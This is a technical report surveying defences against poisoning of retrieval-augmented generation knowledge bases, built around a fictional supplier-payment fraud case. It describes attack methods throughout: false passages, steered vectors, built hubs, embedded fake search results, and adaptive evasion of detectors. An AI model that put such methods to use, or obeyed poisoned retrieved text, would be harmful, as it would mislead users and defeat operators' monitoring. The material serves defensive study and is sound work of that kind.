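Texts written to support one false claim share more vocabulary than genuine passages by different authors. MS-MARCO is an exception because its web snippets often repeat standard wording. Mohanty and colleagues report that they tried and failed to predict these points with a formula based on word overlap, so an operator would have to measure them for each collection. When five passages are retrieved, a single false one already makes up 20%. The full system gave the attacker's answer to 13% of the targeted Natural Questions when one of the five passages was false, and to 42% when two were.

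Using models from three companies did not help, because all three read the same passages. When poison filled the context, their agreement score was 0.96, even though the attack succeeded on almost 99% of the questions. Because agreement was high, the system never triggered the second retrieval. RobustRAG avoids this failure by generating a separate answer from each passage, so a poisoned passage affects only its own vote.

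Detectors based on retrieval scores have a similar weakness. Dahal and Xiong tested one that measures the gap between scores in the retrieved list and declines to answer when the gap looks abnormal. They set it to raise false alarms on about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, it stopped 59 of 60 replies containing the attacker's answer when there was one poisoned text per question, but none of 96 when there were five. A single text that copies the question probably stands out from four ordinary passages, whereas five such texts all have similar scores.

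### An adaptive attacker who gained nothing

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a different result with an attacker who knew the defence. LightRAG retrieves text chunks and also builds a graph of the things the documents mention, with a written description of each thing and relation. The thesis tested it on UK building guidance, with 150 purpose-written questions about specific values, such as the width of an escape stair. An attack counted as a success only if the reply contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. By this strict measure, attacks using five false passages per question succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%).

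The defence had three layers, which He tested in all eight combinations:

- a list of registered documents, with a filter that removes text chunks from any other document;
- a comparison of relations in the graph with a table of verified values;
- a check of the answer against its cited evidence by a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

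The adaptive attacker gained nothing against this defence, for two main reasons that do not involve recognising false text. First, the filter removes any unregistered document regardless of content, so rewording cannot help. Second, combinations that included the NLI check refused 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions, but they also lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones. In the main experiment, the check flagged only answers it could not confirm, never contradictions.

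TriShieldRAG's first ring relied on a feature that the attacker could remove, but the attacker in He's study had no such feature to remove. A list of registered documents would be a sensible control on Northmere's supplier portal, and such a list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in He's main configuration. It would not stop the employee's note, because the note belongs on the list.

The filter removed unregistered chunks, but LightRAG had already copied some of their wording into the graph's descriptions, which no layer inspected. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, its wording still reached the prompt in 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Poisoned text also reached the prompt through these descriptions.

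Many defences have never been tested against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows how the defence works. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained readers assessed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and gave only 48 the best rating, "low concern", for adaptive testing. The share was higher, at 51%, among the 47 papers on poisoning, injection and related integrity problems. Yet 108 of the 118 papers reported that their defence improved protection, and the readers had at least some concern about independence in 109, usually because the designers had tested their own defence. The survey also mentions one adaptive attack that got past document detectors in up to about 96% of cases.

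### Private and newly changed facts

If Delta Castings changed banks, the genuine notice would be a single passage contradicting years of invoices and contracts with the old account number, and no language model would have learned the new number in training. A vote would favour the old account, TriShieldRAG's consistency score would count against the notice, and TrustRAG's second stage would have no relevant knowledge to compare it with. None of the three methods could distinguish the genuine notice from a fraudulent one.

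CorruptRAG attacks by describing the correct answer as outdated. A defence strict enough to reject every such claim would also keep real changes out of the store. In a test with three invented "amendment booklets", the system repeated their content in all 18 answers. Many of these answers also included the correct value, so the scoring counted them as correct. The tone of the replies also gave little warning, since poisoning reduced accuracy among answered questions by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly assertive answers by only 4.3 points.

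An obvious way to screen new text is to check whether it contradicts text already in the store. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used a natural language inference model to compare each addition with the nearest stored sentences, and held back the addition if the estimated probability of a contradiction reached 0.5. For texts that silently changed one fact, the screen had an AUC of 0.18, which means the model tended to rate harmless text as more contradictory than the altered text. Two versions of a contract that differ in one telephone number share nearly every other word, and this overlap led the model to rate one as supporting the other.

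A different signal, based on near-copies with small edits, had an AUC of 0.998 in an exploratory test, but an attacker can avoid detection by rewriting the whole passage. For account and telephone numbers, RAGShield's method of extracting figures and comparing them across sources would probably work better, although it cannot distinguish a genuine change from a false one.

### What a falling success rate can hide

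Dahal and Xiong argue that attack success rate alone is not enough to evaluate a defence. For every question, they saved four answers, two with poison and two without, and used the defence for one answer in each pair. This lets them count both the attacks that a defence prevents and the false answers it introduces.

Dahal and Xiong tested the TrustRAG defence on HotpotQA with one poisoned text. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies both before and after they added TrustRAG, but it had disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others. They read all 40 and found that 16 of the disappearances were real preventions. Of the 20 new appearances, 14 mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it, but six endorsed it where the undefended system had not. The defence was therefore useful overall, although it misled users on those six questions.

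The choice of scoring method can change which defence looks best. The table shows results for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with one poisoned text per question.

| Defence | Replies containing the attacker's answer | Replies judged to endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| RobustRAG, keyword version, adapted | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG, adapted | 46 | 7 |
| Instruction to treat evidence with caution | 70 | 55 |

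The cautionary instruction worsened results on both measures. It did so on HotpotQA too, where judged endorsements rose from 35 to 61. An operator who added such a sentence to the standing instructions without testing it might believe the agent had become safer.

The judge's clear verdicts on endorsement matched those of human readers for 64 of 69 replies, but its results for other replies were inconclusive. When Dahal and Xiong used the judge to check whether TrustRAG's answers to clean questions were correct, the results were inconclusive for 147 of 200 answers on HotpotQA and 139 of 200 on Natural Questions. They conclude that how much TrustRAG worsens answers for ordinary users remains unknown.

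Refusals also distort the attack success rate, as He's results show. A system that refuses every question has a rate of zero. At Northmere, a refusal about a new bank account does little harm if the clerk then telephones the supplier, but an agent that refused most ordinary questions would soon lose its users. A test report therefore needs the shares of correct answers, false answers and refusals, each measured with and without poison.

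### The five cases

| Case | What content screening can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | Detects crude copies of the question; a reworded notice may pass, especially if few genuine passages cover the subject |
| 2. Edited passage | Usually misses one changed number unless a program compares it with another record |
| 3. Steered vector | Passes, because the text is genuine |
| 4. Missing or old passage | Passes, and the missing rule can no longer contradict a false notice |
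| 5. Authorised falsehood | Usually passes; a score that rewards approved sources favours it |

He recommends that organisations admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process, and that people keep checking safety-critical values. Answers should also name the document, edition and date they rely on. If Northmere's agent did this, a clerk would see that the new account number came from a note dated 4 May, not the signed contract, and would know to check the note by telephone.

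## Monitoring the index and its retrieval patterns

Monitoring covers the whole store and compares it with its own past, whereas a clerk who checks where an account number came from protects one payment. If Northmere's agent retrieved the telephone rule 40 times last month and not once this week, an operator can see that something has changed without knowing how it happened.

Northmere can watch writes and deletions, the distribution of the stored vectors, how often searches return each chunk, and the results of a fixed set of test queries. The table shows the traces each case would leave. A trace does not always raise an alarm. For example, the outsider's false notice appears in the write log among all the other uploads from that night.

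| Case | Writes and deletions | Distribution of vectors | Retrieval counts | Fixed test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider's passage | An ordinary upload | Probably nothing | Little, unless it appears for many questions | A new passage in the top five, if a query covers the subject |
| 2. Edited passage | A changed text with no ingestion job | Nothing | Nothing | A wrong telephone number, if a query asks for it |
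| 3. Steered vector | A changed vector with the same text, if the change came after ingestion | Probably nothing | The address passage appears for questions about bank accounts | The address passage rises in the ranking |
| 4. Missing or old passage | A missing identifier, unless the host falsifies the list | Nothing | The rule's count falls to zero | The rule is absent |
| 5. Authorised falsehood | An ordinary write | Probably nothing | Little | As in case 1 |

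### Write logs and snapshots

A write log records who added, changed or deleted each entry, when, and through which job. Like unsigned hashes, the log should be stored where an attacker with stolen database credentials cannot write.

Comparing snapshots catches changes that bypassed the log. Every night, a program lists each chunk's identifier with SHA-256 hashes of its text, metadata and vector. The hashes take about 96 megabytes for a million chunks. The program then compares the list with the previous night's and sorts the differences:

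- new identifiers, such as the false notice and the employee's note;
- missing identifiers, such as the deleted telephone rule;
- changed text, such as the edited contract;
- a changed vector with unchanged text, such as the steered address passage.

Each difference should match an ingestion job or an approved deletion. The last group should be empty unless Northmere has re-embedded something, so even one entry there justifies an investigation. New identifiers are harder to judge because false additions look like legitimate ones.

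A snapshot misses any change that somebody reverses before the next one. It also misses a vector that the employee steered before ingestion, because the first list already contains the steered version. A dishonest host could supply a complete list while searching an index that lacks the rule. Comparing hashes is exact, but none of the monitoring studies discussed below measured how many unexplained differences a working store produces in an ordinary week, so an operator would have to measure this on their own store.

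### What OWASP and MITRE ask for

OWASP, in its 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, asks operators to keep detailed, immutable logs of retrieval activities and to audit the knowledge base regularly for hidden codes and poisoning. It also recommends tagging and classifying the data, and reviewing any dataset combined from different sources. A useful log for Northmere would record the time, user and question for each retrieval, along with the identifier, version and rank of every chunk returned. With those fields, an investigator could find every clerk who saw the false notice.

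MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems (unrelated to the proof system Atlas). *RAG Poisoning*, a page in MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, describes content written so that it is always retrieved for one specific query. D3FEND does not yet link the attack to any digital artifacts that a defender could monitor.

In a related technique, MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection*, the attacker hides a false document inside a regular entry, laid out so that the model treats it as a separate search result. A notice about a supplier's opening hours could contain what looks like a second result, headed "Policy on supplier records". Northmere's log would list only one harmless-looking notice, and nobody could delete the false policy by its own identifier because it has none. MITRE warns that such an entry bypasses data monitoring tools. Both definitions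 describe what an attacker does, so operators must work out what to record. In this case they would need to save the text that reached the prompt as well as the identifiers.

### Hubs

Retrieval logs also show which chunks appear most often. A hub is a chunk that appears in the top results for an unusually large number of different queries. Hubs arise without any attack because, in high-dimensional spaces, a few items lie close to many others. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (Pathak, 2026) gives the example of a support page that essentially suggests restarting a new product and comes up for most questions about it.

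An attacker can build a hub, an item retrieved for many unrelated queries, by placing vectors near the centre of a collection, as the Black-Hole Attack does. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which a hub built from only 100 sample queries ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries. If such an item contains an instruction to the model, the instruction reaches almost every user.

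Cisco, Habler's employer, released the detector as free software. The program scans a store in these steps:

1. Sample queries. The tests used 10,000 per scan, half of them randomly chosen stored vectors and half the centres of clusters of stored vectors. An operator can add real questions.
2. Retrieve the top 20 items for each query and count how often each item appears. High ranks and close matches count for more.
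3. Convert each item's count into a robust z-score, which shows how far it lies from the typical count.
4. Group the queries by topic and measure how evenly the item's appearances spread over the groups.
5. Add a little random noise to the queries, search again, and measure how many of its appearances the item keeps. By default the program does this only for the 200 most suspicious items.
6. Add up the results. By default the z-score has a weight of 1.0, the spread 0.3 and the stability 0.2.

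An ordinary z-score would divide an item's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, but a large hub inflates both. Suppose five items appear 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 times. The mean is 20 and the standard deviation 35, so the last item's z-score is only 2. The robust version uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

z = (h − median) / MAD

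Here the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the last item scores 87. Programs often multiply the MAD by about 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, which would lower the score to about 59.

For the spread over topics, let p_c be the share of an item's appearances that comes from query group c, out of C groups:

spread = −(1 / log C) × Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the groups

An item that appears equally often in every group scores 1, and one that appears in only one group scores 0. The general-purpose hubs in the tests scored 0.92.

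The stability measure is harder to interpret. Habler and colleagues argue that hubs keep appearing when queries shift slightly, so their detector gives more stable items a higher score. They also credit the detector with catching a fragile kind of hub that changed by up to 68% under noise. By their own definition, such a hub would score lower for stability, and they report no detection rate for it.

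### What a 0.2% alert budget means

Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs, built without using knowledge of the detector, in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. They then reviewed the highest-scoring items, up to a fixed share of the collection called the alert budget. With a budget of 0.2%, or ten items, they found nine of the ten hubs. At 0.4%, they found all ten, along with ten harmless items. In FiQA, a text collection about finance, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores.

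In a store of a million documents, an alert budget of 0.2% means 2,000 alerts. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 33 hours. If the store contained ten hubs, at least 1,990 of the alerts would be false. The default labels would create even more work, because the program marks the top 1%, or 10,000 documents, as high risk even if nobody has attacked the store.

A fixed score threshold could reduce that number. Habler and colleagues scanned a million ordinary web passages from MS MARCO, and all scored below 10, while the hubs planted in their other tests scored 13 to 17. A threshold of 10 would therefore have raised no alerts on the clean passages. But they did not plant hubs among those million passages, so the test does not show that a hub there would also score above 10.

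The size of the store can affect the scores. If the store holds a million passages, 10,000 queries with 20 results each can return at most 200,000 of them, so at least 800,000 never appear. The median and MAD of the retrieval counts are then both zero, and the program has to divide by a substitute for the MAD, which changes every score. Before choosing a threshold, an operator should plant a few harmless test hubs in a copy of the store and check their scores.

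The detector also becomes less accurate if hostile items make up much of the store. Using the z-score alone, it separated hubs from other items perfectly in five collections when hubs made up at most 2% of the items. At 30%, the average AUC was 0.82, and the AUC for a collection of program code was 0.62. Habler and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

### Why poison aimed at one question is no hub

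The false notice about Delta Castings needs to appear only when a clerk asks about a changed bank account. Suppose Northmere's store holds 5,000 chunks and the scan again fills 200,000 places, an average of 40 per chunk. If 30 of the 10,000 sampled queries concern changed accounts and the notice appears for all of them, its count is 30, so the most dangerous passage in the store would appear less often than the average chunk.

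Habler and colleagues found the same problem with hubs aimed at one subject. They placed ten of these in a collection with 15 harmless general hubs and reviewed the ten highest scores. All ten belonged to harmless hubs. When they restricted the queries to the targeted subject, the scan found all ten hostile hubs. Northmere could run a separate scan with questions about supplier payments, but the telephone rule would also score highly because it answers most of those questions.

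### Looking for unusual vectors

Another approach ignores queries and looks for stored vectors in unusual positions. Wanger tested two standard detectors in research on hiding data in embeddings. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the vectors at random values, and an unusual vector ends up alone after few splits. One-Class SVM learns a boundary around clean examples and flags what falls outside it. Wanger trained both on 27 clean vectors and tested them on 41 others, each in its original and altered form.

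| Change to the vectors | Similarity to the original | AUC, Isolation Forest | AUC, One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rotation | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak noise | 0.964 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Medium noise | 0.874 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same amount added to every vector | 0.527 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong noise | 0.336 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both detectors caught crude changes but did no better than chance on small rotations. The rotation result held on four other embedding models and, with one of them, on two larger collections of 16,763 and 10,002 chunks.

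Larger rotations also seemed undetectable at first. Wanger tried 35 settings on artificial random vectors, and neither detector exceeded an AUC of 0.53. But tests on random vectors can understate how well a detector works on real embeddings. Real embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space, and a large rotation moves them out of it. One-Class SVM reached an AUC of about 0.9 on them with 256 bytes hidden in each vector, and 1.00 with 512 bytes. Training it on 6,705 vectors from a medical collection made it even more sensitive.

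An attacker who knows the detector can evade it. In a separate test, Wanger let a program adjust each vector within a fixed limit until One-Class SVM rated it as normal. That detector had scored an AUC of 1.00 against random noise of the same size. Against the adjusted vectors, both detectors scored an AUC of zero, meaning they rated every altered vector as more normal than every clean one. The adjusted vectors had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals. Wanger did not check whether they could still carry hidden data.

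These tests concern hiding data, which is a different task from steering a search. Rotating all stored vectors together preserves the angles between them, so it does not bring one passage closer to a question than its neighbours. If the rotation is small, the angles to an unrotated question hardly change either. The chance-level result therefore does not show that a detector would miss the steered address passage. A detector is still likely to miss it for a different reason. The employee turns the passage towards questions about bank accounts, where genuine chunks such as the telephone rule already lie, so its new position is probably not unusual. Wanger recommends such detectors only as a first filter and relies on VectorPin's signatures for integrity.

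### Comparing sensitive and ordinary questions

In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton described five ways to find poisoned documents and tested four of them on documents from Wikipedia and Security Stack Exchange. The table gives the best F1 score of each method. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of poisoned documents found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | What it measures | Wikipedia | Security |
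|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | Distance from the centre of the collection | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Keyword anomaly | Average rarity of the document's words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Temporal pattern | A sudden rise in how often searches return a document | Not tested | Not tested |
| Query pattern differential (QPD) | Share of retrievals that come from sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |
| Clustering | Pairs of documents that keep appearing together | 0.182 | 0.003 |

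All four tested methods did much worse on the security collection. The attack vocabulary in Thornton's documents, such as "bypass" and "injection", is rare in Wikipedia but normal on a security site. A false notice about bank accounts would be similarly hard to detect in a knowledge base for accounts staff.

QPD lost the least because it depends on how searches use a document and not on the document's own words:

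QPD = s / (s + b)

Here s is the number of sensitive questions for which the document appears, and b is the number of harmless ones. If the false notice appeared for 38 sensitive questions and one harmless one, it would score 38/39 = 0.97. But the telephone rule is meant to answer the same sensitive questions, so it would also score high, at 40/42 = 0.95 if it appeared for 40 sensitive questions and two harmless ones. QPD would give Northmere a short list of passages that influence payments for a person to read, but it could not identify which of them is false.

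Thornton estimates that QPD would raise fewer than ten false alarms a day while finding 67% of the poisoned documents in Wikipedia and 17% in the security collection. The daily figures, 9.7 and 6.8, are exactly 0.01% of the documents in each collection, so they are based on one scan a day and not on traffic.

The results for the keyword anomaly method contradict each other. At its stated operating point on the security collection, the method finds two thirds of the poisoned documents with 68 false alarms. Even with only three poisoned documents, that would give an F1 of about 0.05, five times the best reported F1. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory, and they are better evidence for the comparison between collections than for any single figure.

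### Counting before a document enters

A hub does damage before the next scan, so some designs count retrievals when a document is added. Pathak studied one of these admission checks in August 2026. The store keeps a set of real past questions, called sentinels. When a new document arrives, the program counts how many sentinels would return it in their top results and rejects it if the count reaches a threshold τ. In the main tests τ was 14, which wrongly rejected one harmless document in a thousand.

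The check is weak when users begin to ask about a new subject, because no sentinel covers it yet. The program can add sentinels only from questions that it has seen, and while the subject is new, each of those questions also returns the hub. The number E of questions that the hub reaches before the check can stop it is therefore at least

E ≥ m + (τ − c₀) / r, with the fraction rounded up

Here m is the number of questions the program needs to recognise the new subject, c₀ is the number of existing sentinels that already return the hub, and r is how much each new question adds to the count. With m = 5, a threshold of τ = 14, c₀ = 2 and r = 1, at least 5 + 12 = 17 questions receive the hub. Faster computers don't reduce this number, because the program can detect the hub only after users have asked enough questions. A program that stops adding sentinels once one covers the subject never reaches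 the threshold, and in Pathak's simulation the hub was still active after 1,000 questions.

The program must also remove the document from the store once its count is high enough. Checking documents only when they arrive would leave the hub in place, so the program has to recount existing documents whenever it adds sentinels.

Approximate search makes the delay longer, because it sometimes fails to return the hub to a sentinel. Pathak tested this on 8.8 million web passages, with medical questions about COVID-19 as the new subject. With exact search, the hub reached 17.5 questions. With an HNSW index that found 64% of the true nearest passages, the hub would have reached 31.5 questions if they had been searched exactly. When the index found only 47%, the program stopped the hub in only a quarter of the runs. Comparing each new document exactly with the sentinels, while leaving the ordinary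 search approximate, brought the number of questions reached back to 17.5 at every setting. With 5,000 sentinels, this check took 0.04 milliseconds, while adding the document to the index took 46 milliseconds.

The formula applies only while a subject is new. As genuine documents on the subject accumulate, they push the hub out of the results even with no check in place. Northmere's policies already cover changed bank accounts, so the admission check would have to catch the false notice by its count alone. If ten of the sentinels concern changed accounts, the notice scores at most about ten and enters the index. If twenty do, the program rejects the notice, but it would probably also reject a new edition of the telephone rule.

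### Fixed test queries

An operator can directly monitor the results that matter most. Northmere could write 50 questions about payments, record which chunks should be retrieved for each, and run the questions every night and after every large import. For the question about Delta Castings, the telephone rule should rank first and the contract should contain the right number. The program should compare the retrieved chunks and their text before it checks the answers, since a language model can word the same answer differently each time.

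Wanger ran a test that resembles this practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 68 chunks, and Wanger used all 204 as search queries before and after altering the stored vectors. The right chunk came first for 82.8% of the questions on the clean store, and a small rotation didn't change that figure. It fell to 80.4% with medium noise and to 74.5% when the same amount was added to every vector.

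Wanger considers the 2.4-point drop small enough to pass for natural variation, which is true of an average over changing traffic. With fixed questions and a store to which nobody has added anything, the same drop means about five lost first-place rankings, and an operator could examine each one.

The test made detection easier than it would be in practice. It altered every vector, whereas an attacker at Northmere would alter one or a few. It also used three questions for every chunk, which no operator could write for a store of a million chunks. None of the studies discussed here measured how often fixed queries catch a targeted attack in a working store.

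The value of the test questions probably depends on their subjects. At the 0.3% rate that Zou and colleagues found for untargeted questions, 100 test questions on other subjects would have about a 26% chance of revealing any poison (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰). Northmere should therefore test the questions that a fraudster would target, in several wordings. It should also keep them secret and mix them with ordinary traffic, because a dishonest host could otherwise recognise the nightly test and use the complete index only for those questions.

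### Telling honest drift from tampering

All four signals also change for legitimate reasons. When Northmere adds a product line, the centre of the collection shifts, new chunks enter the top five, and staff ask new questions. Pathak looked for such shifts in queries using Wikipedia's reading statistics. Five subject areas that earlier queries did not cover appeared between late 2019 and the spring of 2020, but none appeared in six consecutive months of 2023. A sudden change in what people ask may therefore be rare enough to investigate, at least for a broad public site.

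The pattern of a change is a better clue to its cause than the number of entries affected. Adding documents creates new identifiers but leaves existing texts and vectors unchanged. Switching to a new embedding model changes every vector but no text. Tampering typically changes a few entries, and no approved job explains the changes. Northmere should therefore compare each alert with its record of imports, deletions and software changes before anyone reads the passages. This comparison would miss the false notice, because an approved import explains why a chunk is new but doesn't show that it is true.

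Detectors that learn what is normal need more care. If Northmere retrained one every night on the store's current contents, the detector would learn to treat poison that had gone unnoticed for a day as normal. Northmere should train it on a snapshot that somebody has checked, and replace that snapshot only after a review.

After a change of embedding model, the old vectors cannot be compared with the new ones, and the detector's training data and any similarity thresholds no longer apply. The test queries remain usable because each is paired with the chunks it should return. But when a million vectors change in one night, a single steered vector no longer stands out in the list of differences. Before accepting the new snapshot as its baseline, Northmere should recompute the vectors on a second machine and compare the two sets.

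## Limiting exposure time, tracing poison and recovering

An alert about a poisoned passage usually comes after searches have begun to return it. Until someone removes the passage, every user whose question matches it will receive it. The harm therefore depends on both whether a detector finds the passage and how long it stays in the results.

### How long a poisoned entry stays visible

In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, an October 2026 paper about stores that take in new text continuously, Xu and colleagues define the poisoning exposure of an entry as

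E_p = t_contain − t_visible

Here t_visible is the moment when a search can first return the malicious entry, and t_contain is the moment when searches stop returning it. Detection happens between the two and does not end the exposure by itself. Erasing the entry from disk may come much later.

Suppose Northmere's pipeline indexes the outsider's false notice at 02:00 on a Tuesday. The checker never makes mistakes, but it has a long queue and doesn't reach the notice until 14:00 on Thursday, so the exposure is 60 hours. If clerks ask about changed bank accounts four times a working day, about ten of them receive the notice. The checker's detection rate in a test report would still be 100%, because that rate doesn't account for delay.

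### Three admission policies

A store can show new text immediately, only after a check, or for a limited time while the check is pending. Showing it immediately gives staff the newest information but leaves poison in the results until somebody finds it. Waiting for the check keeps unchecked text out of the results, but a slow checker also delays every genuine notice.

Xu and colleagues propose a protocol for the third policy. Each entry is in one of four states, and searches return only provisional and trusted entries:

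- Provisional: the entry is waiting for its check and has not reached its deadline.
- Trusted: the entry has passed one check of its source, such as a signature, and another of its content.
- Hidden: the deadline passed before the checker approved the entry. A later approval makes it trusted.
- Revoked: somebody has withdrawn the entry.

A separate program enforces the deadlines without waiting for the checker. If both jobs shared one queue, a backlog of checks would also delay enforcement. When the checker was 50 times too slow, entries stayed visible for about 50 times the deadline with a shared queue and about one deadline without it.

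If approval and deadline arrive almost together, the order in which the control database records them decides the outcome. A checker that finishes in time but records its result late cannot extend the entry's visibility. This gives a bound on unvetted exposure E_u, the time for which searches can return an unchecked entry:

E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide

T_p is the deadline, measured from when an entry first becomes visible, and δ_hide is the enforcement delay, the time from that deadline until searches stop returning the entry.

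The enforcement delay depends on where the store checks an entry's state. When the vector store Milvus filtered entries inside its index, the median delay was about 0.3 seconds and the 95th percentile was up to 0.43 seconds under its two looser consistency settings. A deadline of one second could therefore allow 1.43 seconds of exposure.

A program can instead look up each result's state after the search and drop the hidden entries. Hiding an entry then takes effect almost immediately, but too few results may remain. With 30% of entries hidden and no spare results fetched, searches returned 38 to 70% of the passages they should have, depending on where the hidden entries lay. Fetching four times as many candidates raised this to 100%.

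An entry can be provisional only once, but because this rule applies to entries rather than their text, an attacker who uploaded a slightly changed notice every night would probably get a new period of visibility each time.

### What the deadline saved and cost

Xu and colleagues tested the policies on 600 newsgroup posts. They added six poisoned passages that repeated the targeted queries, and ran the test on five sets of posts and queries. The checker was a stand-in that always gave the right verdict, so the test isolates the effect of timing. The table gives the median number of times a search returned poison while the checker had a backlog.

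| Policy | Poisoned retrievals |
|---|---|
| Visible at once, never checked | 49 |
| Visible at once, checked later, no deadline | 34 |
| Visible for up to one second pending a check | 7 |
| Visible only after a check | 0 |

A perfect checker that ran late prevented only 15 of the 49 poisoned retrievals. Adding the deadline reduced the remaining 34 to 7. When the checker kept up, there were 3 poisoned retrievals with or without a deadline, because it gave its verdict before the deadline. Longer deadlines allowed more poisoned retrievals, from 1 at 0.15 seconds to 14 at two seconds.

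This reduction also interrupted access to genuine entries. Under backlog, they became visible within three milliseconds, but all six in each run reached the deadline unchecked and were hidden. Five of the six reappeared after a median gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still hidden when measurement ended. Checking entries before showing them avoided these gaps but delayed the first appearance of genuine entries to 6.3 seconds.

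The deadline cannot correct a wrong verdict. When the researchers made the checker approve one, two or three poisoned passages, the median rose from 7 to 9, 13 and 15 respectively. They also tried a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages made by the method it was tuned on but only 4 of 64 made by another. It also rejected 65 of 320 genuine passages. Any poisoned passage it approved was still visible when the test ended.

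The experiments lasted seconds and ended at retrieval, so they do not show how many false answers the deadline would prevent. Checking first is the better policy for Northmere's supplier notices, because the pipeline indexes them overnight and a check that finishes before the office opens delays nobody. Provisional visibility is more useful for text that loses its value within minutes, such as a notice that a payment system is down.

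### Tracing a bad answer with RAGForensics

Once somebody reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the stored text behind it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAGForensics, which starts from the user's question and the wrong answer:

1. Retrieve the top five passages for the question.
2. Give a language model the question, the wrong answer and one passage, and ask whether the passage tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore whether the answer is true.
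3. Set aside every passage that the model flags and retrieve again.
4. Stop once five passages have passed as harmless.

The repetition matters because other copies of the poison may rank just below the top five. If Northmere removed only the notice the clerk saw, a second could take its place.

RAGForensics correctly classified at least 97.4% of the examined passages across three attacks and three question sets, with five poisoned texts per question. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker added to the poisoned text either the correct answer or a sentence claiming that the text would lead the model to that answer.

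A wrong answer may also come from the language model's training. To test for this, the operator removes the flagged passages and asks the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it.

### RAGOrigin and attacks that cause refusals

Some poisoned texts make a system refuse to answer instead of giving a false answer. RAGForensics missed 54 to 87% of the poisoned texts from four attacks set up this way on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper largely by the researchers behind RAGForensics, attributes this to instructions inside the texts that misled the model judging them.

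Their second system, RAGOrigin, measures each passage's effect without asking a model to judge it. To determine how far down the ranking to look, it first takes the passages in groups of five, has the language model answer from each group alone, and stops when half of the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. If the first group produces it and the second does not, the search ends with ten candidates.

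Each candidate u then receives a score:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the vectors of the passage and the question. SC measures how well a small language model predicts the question's words after reading the passage. GC measures how well the model predicts the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question. The program rescales all three to make them comparable. It then uses K-means to split the candidates into two groups by score, and labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

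Across nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin found almost all the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine candidates. After the researchers deleted the flagged texts, the attacks succeeded on at most 1% of the questions. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

### What tracing takes for granted

Both systems need someone to report a suspicious answer first. A clerk who reads that Northmere accepts new bank accounts by email may see nothing wrong until Delta Castings calls about an unpaid invoice. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for the attacker's answer in retrieved documents without such a report, and claims that TRACE has better detection than RAGForensics.

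The report also has to be honest, as *Who Taught the Lie?* explicitly assumes. Neither system can determine which answer is true. If a dishonest employee reported "telephone the supplier" as a wrong answer, the systems would probably flag the telephone rule, because it produces that answer. A person should therefore read the flagged passages before anyone deletes them.

Both systems repeat the search on the current store instead of using retrieval logs, so they would miss a notice that the attacker had since deleted. They also cannot identify the cause when the host has removed the telephone rule, because no stored text produced the error. Logging the text of the chunks in each prompt helps in both cases. RAGCharacter, the system in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), logs the evidence behind each answer, then masks parts of the text and replays the prompt to find the characters responsible.

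### Copies that survive deletion

Deleting a source document does not remove the chunks, caches and memories that programs made from it. Eric (2026) demonstrates a simple case in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Taiwanese blog post on poisoned knowledge bases. Someone changed a refund period from 30 to 180 days, and the operator revoked the false version at the source. All five test queries still retrieved 180 days until the operator rebuilt the search collection, after which none did. This outcome follows from the design of the demonstration, but an operator who checked only the list of source documents would have believed the problem was solved.

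Removing a chunk from the index may not erase its data, because many stores only mark the vector as deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) points out that the search interface then correctly returns nothing, but the vector remains in the storage files and may stay in a backup for months. The paper is about privacy, but restoring such a backup would also bring back Northmere's false notice.

A deleted vector may still influence later searches. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that results after a deletion should be statistically indistinguishable from those of a store that never held the record. In a graph index, the links between neighbouring vectors may depend on the deleted one, so hiding it does not recreate the graph that would have existed without it. Northmere can avoid this problem by building a new index from its inventory of approved entries.

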